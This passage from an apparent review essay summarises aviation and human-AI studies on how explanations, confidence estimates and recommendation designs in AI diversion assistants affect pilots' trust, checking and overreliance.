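NASA developed a planner that recommends diversion airports to an operator on the ground, who would support several aircraft with reduced crews. In 2016, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots play this operator (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). Each pilot had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios.

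The planner explained its recommendations at one of three levels. The lowest level showed the recommended airport and runway with basic facts such as the runway's length. The middle level added the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 per cent. The highest level also gave reasons, with factors from the route, the approach and the landing. The best available diversion had an estimated chance of at least 80 per cent for half of the aircraft and between 40 and 65 per cent for the others.

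Pilots' trust rose with the level of explanation and was highest when the planner gave reasons, but they checked its recommendations less when it showed the estimate. They opened the weather broadcast or approach charts behind a recommendation 62 to 65 per cent of the time without the estimate and 28 to 44 per cent of the time with it. Adding the reasons made no significant difference to checking, so the estimate seems to have caused most of the drop.

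The estimate also changed which aircraft pilots focused on. Without it, pilots looked at alternative airports about equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft, 74 and 73 per cent of the time. With it, they did so 38 per cent of the time for low-risk aircraft and 76 per cent for high-risk ones. This is a sensible use of limited time if the estimates are right. But if the planner wrongly gave a dangerous landing a 95 per cent chance of success, pilots would probably scrutinise that aircraft the least.

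The paper's abstract reports that agreement also increased with transparency, but the increase was not statistically significant. Agreement was high throughout, between 73 and 95 per cent. The planner always recommended the option it estimated to be best, and the researchers planted no errors in it. The experiment therefore can't show whether pilots who checked less would also have missed more mistakes.

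### More detail, but little more trust

A test of DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System gave a different result for trust. In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) tested a version that monitors the route and destination and warns pilots of problems. Eighteen pilots used it in an Airbus A320-family simulator on two flights to Munich. On one flight, the crosswind there rose above the company's limit, and on the other, snow threatened to close both runways.

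Nine pilots had two explanatory pages that the comparison group did not. One gave the data source and a confidence level for each message, and the other showed how each factor contributed to an airport's rating. Ternus matched the groups by age and attitude to AI. Both groups averaged 3.67 out of 5 on a direct question about trust after the first flight and 3.78 after the second.

The longer trust questionnaires showed no significant difference either, except on one question about whether pilots had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second flight, the group with explanations averaged 3.78 on that question and the other group 2.67. With so many questions and only nine pilots in each group, one significant result could be due to chance.

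Pilots were more favourable in the interviews, saying the extra pages helped them trust the system. They particularly valued the data source, and several wanted a link to the original report and a timestamp. Pilots were unsure what they would gain from the confidence level. Some who had the explanatory pages forgot they could open the message details, which may partly explain the small effect. Ternus wrote the system's messages by hand because the AI for this version did not exist yet, and measured opinions of the system rather than the pilots' ability to catch its errors.

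Air traffic controllers also gave mixed responses to a visual explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students used software that proposes course changes to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed solution, and the other added a heatmap of the courses the software had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. Controllers could use the heatmap to answer contrastive questions, such as whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

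Brain activity readings indicated that the controllers had a lower mental workload with the heatmap, and they were more willing to use the software. Both effects were small and barely statistically significant. The heatmap did not change how much the controllers thought the software would improve their work. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants considered it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

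The lower workload may mean that the heatmap made the solution easier to check, or that it reassured controllers so that they checked less, as the risk estimate did in NASA's experiment. Cartocci and colleagues did not measure whether controllers caught wrong solutions, so their results fit both interpretations.

### An airport that was filling up

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, did include a flawed recommendation, in a situation much like the South example. Thirty-two professional pilots flew a simulated A320 with a diversion assistant on a tablet. Every version had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying times and remaining fuel. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

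- The baseline showed only the table, once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version suggested up to three airports in an emergency and marked weak points in yellow or red.
- The continuous-support version showed the table with coloured warnings throughout the flight but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

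In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The assistant recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of room. The assistant did not take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that it considered only what was in the table.

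| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues counted the first column as overreliance. The difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain. Recommendations made overreliance an estimated six times as likely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the baseline. The results also do not establish that the combined version was safer than recommendations alone, since comparing 6 of 8 with 3 of 8 on the same test gives *p* ≈ 0.16.

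The second column is a better measure of error detection because pilots could make a good decision without noticing the problem. Two pilots with the baseline avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, and they did not mention traffic.

The assistant calculated each recommendation as a weighted sum of scores for the criteria, and the colours showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed. Every entry for Hanover was correct, but the table left out the traffic, just as an itemised score can leave out the fire crew's hours. Two of the three pilots who set the recommendations aside and thought of their own options noticed the traffic.

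The colours also influenced pilots who received no recommendation. The assistant marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Baseline pilots saw the same information without the colour and dismissed it or did not mention it. Many pilots with the coloured versions also considered the runway safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one using continuous support said the red had drawn his attention towards Hanover.

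In another scenario, in which a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots' agreement with the assistant was weak evidence that it had influenced them. The assistant favoured Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. But seven of the eight baseline pilots, who had no AI, also chose it, because it was about ten minutes closer than the main alternative.

### Results from other fields

Most experiments outside aviation use simpler tasks and people without specialist training, but they often show the same pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The persuasive explanation in the invented example has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of overreliance among experts too, including in medicine.

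In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as pilots do when they consider diverting a flight. Explanations did not significantly change the result. These averages cover many kinds of explanation, so some kinds may still help.

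Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when it explained them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

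Mayne and colleagues reported a more positive result in 2026. They found that self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour, but they tested this by having other language models read the explanations. People with little time may read them less carefully.

### The cost of checking

Explanations often fail to expose mistakes. The leading account is that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check, and Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations don't do this. A user who would have to solve the whole problem again to verify a recommendation may reasonably accept it without checking.

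Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. The difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected overreliance. Explanations could reduce it when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Zhang and colleagues doubt that real tasks often meet this condition.

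The account can be written as a simple inequality. A pilot who weighs the costs will check a recommendation if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is how likely she thinks it is to be wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, *L* is the harm from following wrong advice, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose *p* is 0.1, *d* is 0.5, and she would give up 60 minutes to avoid the mistake. Checking is then worth 3 minutes to her. If it takes five minutes to find and compare the weather reports, she will accept the recommendation. If the assistant displays both reports and she can compare them in 30 seconds, she will check.

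A confidence figure can make checking seem less worthwhile without making it any easier. If "95 per cent" persuades her that *p* is only 0.05, checking is worth 1.5 minutes to her instead of 3. This could explain why NASA's risk estimates led pilots to check less.

The pilot can check the explanation "weather is worse at North" in seconds by comparing two reports, but it may not settle the decision. For example, a 20-knot crosswind at North is worse than a 12-knot crosswind at South, but both are within the aircraft's 30-knot limit. The explanation "North crosswind 36, limit 30, tower report 14:20" is more useful because she can check the figure and immediately see that it rules out North.

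An attribution score such as "weather +8, runway +4" gives the pilot much less to check. She can't recalculate it in the cockpit, and even a correct score only describes how the network reached its recommendation, not whether South is the better airport. The score might still expose an absurd reason, such as "airport name +6", which would give her grounds for suspicion without any calculation. Usually, though, the factors will look sensible and the scores won't help her much in deciding whether to go to South.

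The Hanover scenario shows where this account is incomplete. The table and its colours made it easy to check runways, fuel and weather, but none of those checks could reveal the traffic problem, so *d* was zero for the mistake that mattered. An explanation may even make a missing factor harder to notice by directing attention to the listed ones. An assistant could counter this with a line such as "Traffic not considered". Pilots already knew in general that the assistant ignored anything outside the table, but general knowledge is easier to forget than a specific reminder beside the recommendation.

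Pilots' comments suggest that they consider the effort of checking a system's output. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed two mock-ups of a diversion assistant to three experienced pilots. All three said they would need to be able to rely on such a system before using it. One said that if he had to worry about missing information or miscalculations, using the system would occupy him more than making the decision himself. The researchers concluded that, during an emergency, pilots refuse to work out how far to trust the system.

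Yet the two airline pilots also said they never trust anything blindly. Both positions can hold if pilots are willing to check data but not an algorithm. None of the three was interested in how the AI worked internally, but all wanted to know where it got its information. In Zhang and colleagues' later study, 17 of 32 pilots asked exactly what the assistant had considered, for example whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. These questions are consistent with the finding that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources.

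One of the pilots Storath and colleagues interviewed said that a screenshot from a certified system could help him defend his decision in court. If so, a pilot who follows wrong advice may face less personal risk than one who rejects correct advice, which could lead pilots to accept more recommendations even when they have doubts.

### Evidence for and against each airport

The assistant could help the pilot assess both airports instead of recommending South and defending it. Miller calls this "evaluative AI". For North, the assistant might list the shorter distance and extra fuel in its favour and the crosswind against it. For South, it would list the acceptable wind and the longer flight. It would do the same for a third airport if the pilot proposed one.

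In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared an AI that recommends an option with one that gives evidence for and against each option. People given the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less when it was wrong, but they were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. The experiments did not involve pilots, so they don't show how the method would work for a pilot with only a few minutes of fuel to spare.

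Zhang and colleagues describe a medical system that avoids recommendations in another way. It shows pathologists the parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without revealing how it classified them. The designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, which leads to more false alarms. If the pathologists find no cancer in the marked areas, they can be fairly sure there is none elsewhere. This makes a huge image much less work to check.

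A cockpit assistant that similarly flagged every possible problem at each airport would raise false alarms, and these would be harmful if pilots reacted to them as they did to Berlin's red runway. Evidence also takes time to read. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots valued having so much information in one place, but six found the amount overwhelming. Fourteen said recommendations and rankings helped them focus on good options quickly.

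### Choosing before seeing the recommendation

The assistant could also ask the pilot to choose an airport before it shows its own choice. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on AI advice. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, such methods reduce overreliance, but users find them less pleasant. Users also get no help while they make their first decision, when they may need it most.

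Several pilots in the study suggested this approach. One compared it to good teamwork in the cockpit, where the first officer may simply agree if the captain announces a favourite airport. If the first officer speaks first, the crew gets two independent opinions. If an assistant waited until the pilot had considered the airports herself, its agreement would be more informative. If it disagreed, she could ask "Why not North?" about an airport she had already considered.

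Waiting takes little time if the pilot already has an airport in mind, but it could take several minutes if she has to compare a dozen airports alone. A practical compromise would be to show her the facts at once and hold back only the ranking, with a button to reveal it in an emergency. None of these aviation studies tested that design.

### Help before the emergency

Continuous support is meant to give pilots time to think by moving some of the work earlier in the flight. The pilots Storath and colleagues studied already planned ahead this way without AI, and one said he would need to use a system every day to be able to use it in an abnormal situation.

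Zhang and colleagues timed pilots from the moment they opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode until they announced their choice. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided on average 85 seconds faster than those with the baseline, pilots with continuous support 99 seconds faster, and pilots with both 119 seconds faster. The 85-second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the other two were significant. The three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

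In the heart-attack scenario, pilots decided 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone. That is a large difference in an emergency, but it also fell short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.073). Many pilots with the combined version had already planned to use Casablanca if something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without preparation had to check it before deciding. In the Hamburg scenario, where there was no hurry, decision times did not differ significantly.

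These times exclude the minutes that pilots spent with the assistant before the emergency, and the researchers did not measure workload. Pilots with continuous support also received hints and saw the table earlier, so some of the benefit may have come from having the information sooner, with or without AI. A baseline group that could use the plain table throughout the flight would help separate these effects.

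Preparation was less useful when the situation changed. Handling the engine failure took several minutes, during which the aircraft moved and the pilots' earlier understanding of their situation became outdated. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, but after the closure they needed an airport convenient for passengers and the airline. An assistant could update its hints after such a change, but the pilot would still need time to read them.

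### Trials without reported results

A trial of AIR-DA, the JARVIS project's assistant, may add to this evidence. From 29 September to 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots completed three phases of flight in a cockpit simulator, both with and without the assistant. According to CORDIS, the researchers recorded the pilots' strategic decisions and used eye tracking to see how they divided their attention. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the study, and DLR's November 2025 announcement included the research questions but no findings.

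Eye tracking could show directly whether an explanation leads pilots to look at the underlying data or to stop looking at it. However, a study can measure overreliance only if the assistant is sometimes wrong, and the announcements contain no information about whether AIR-DA ever was.

A Stanford team has tested an assistant that searches checklists and manuals when something goes wrong and, according to Stanford University (2026), returns guidance within seconds. FlightGlobal reports that 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without it. The trials were meant to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnose ambiguous faults, and the results appear to be pending. If the assistant shows the passage it relied on, a pilot can compare the advice with a manual she already knows.

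Some assistants may improve decisions even if their explanations contribute little. The SafeTeam project tested one that helps airline pilots judge whether an approach is stable enough to continue. It reported a safety benefit, especially in pilots' compliance with the rules for abandoning an approach. To find out whether explanations add to such a benefit, researchers would need to test the same assistant with and without explanations, including on some approaches where its advice is wrong.
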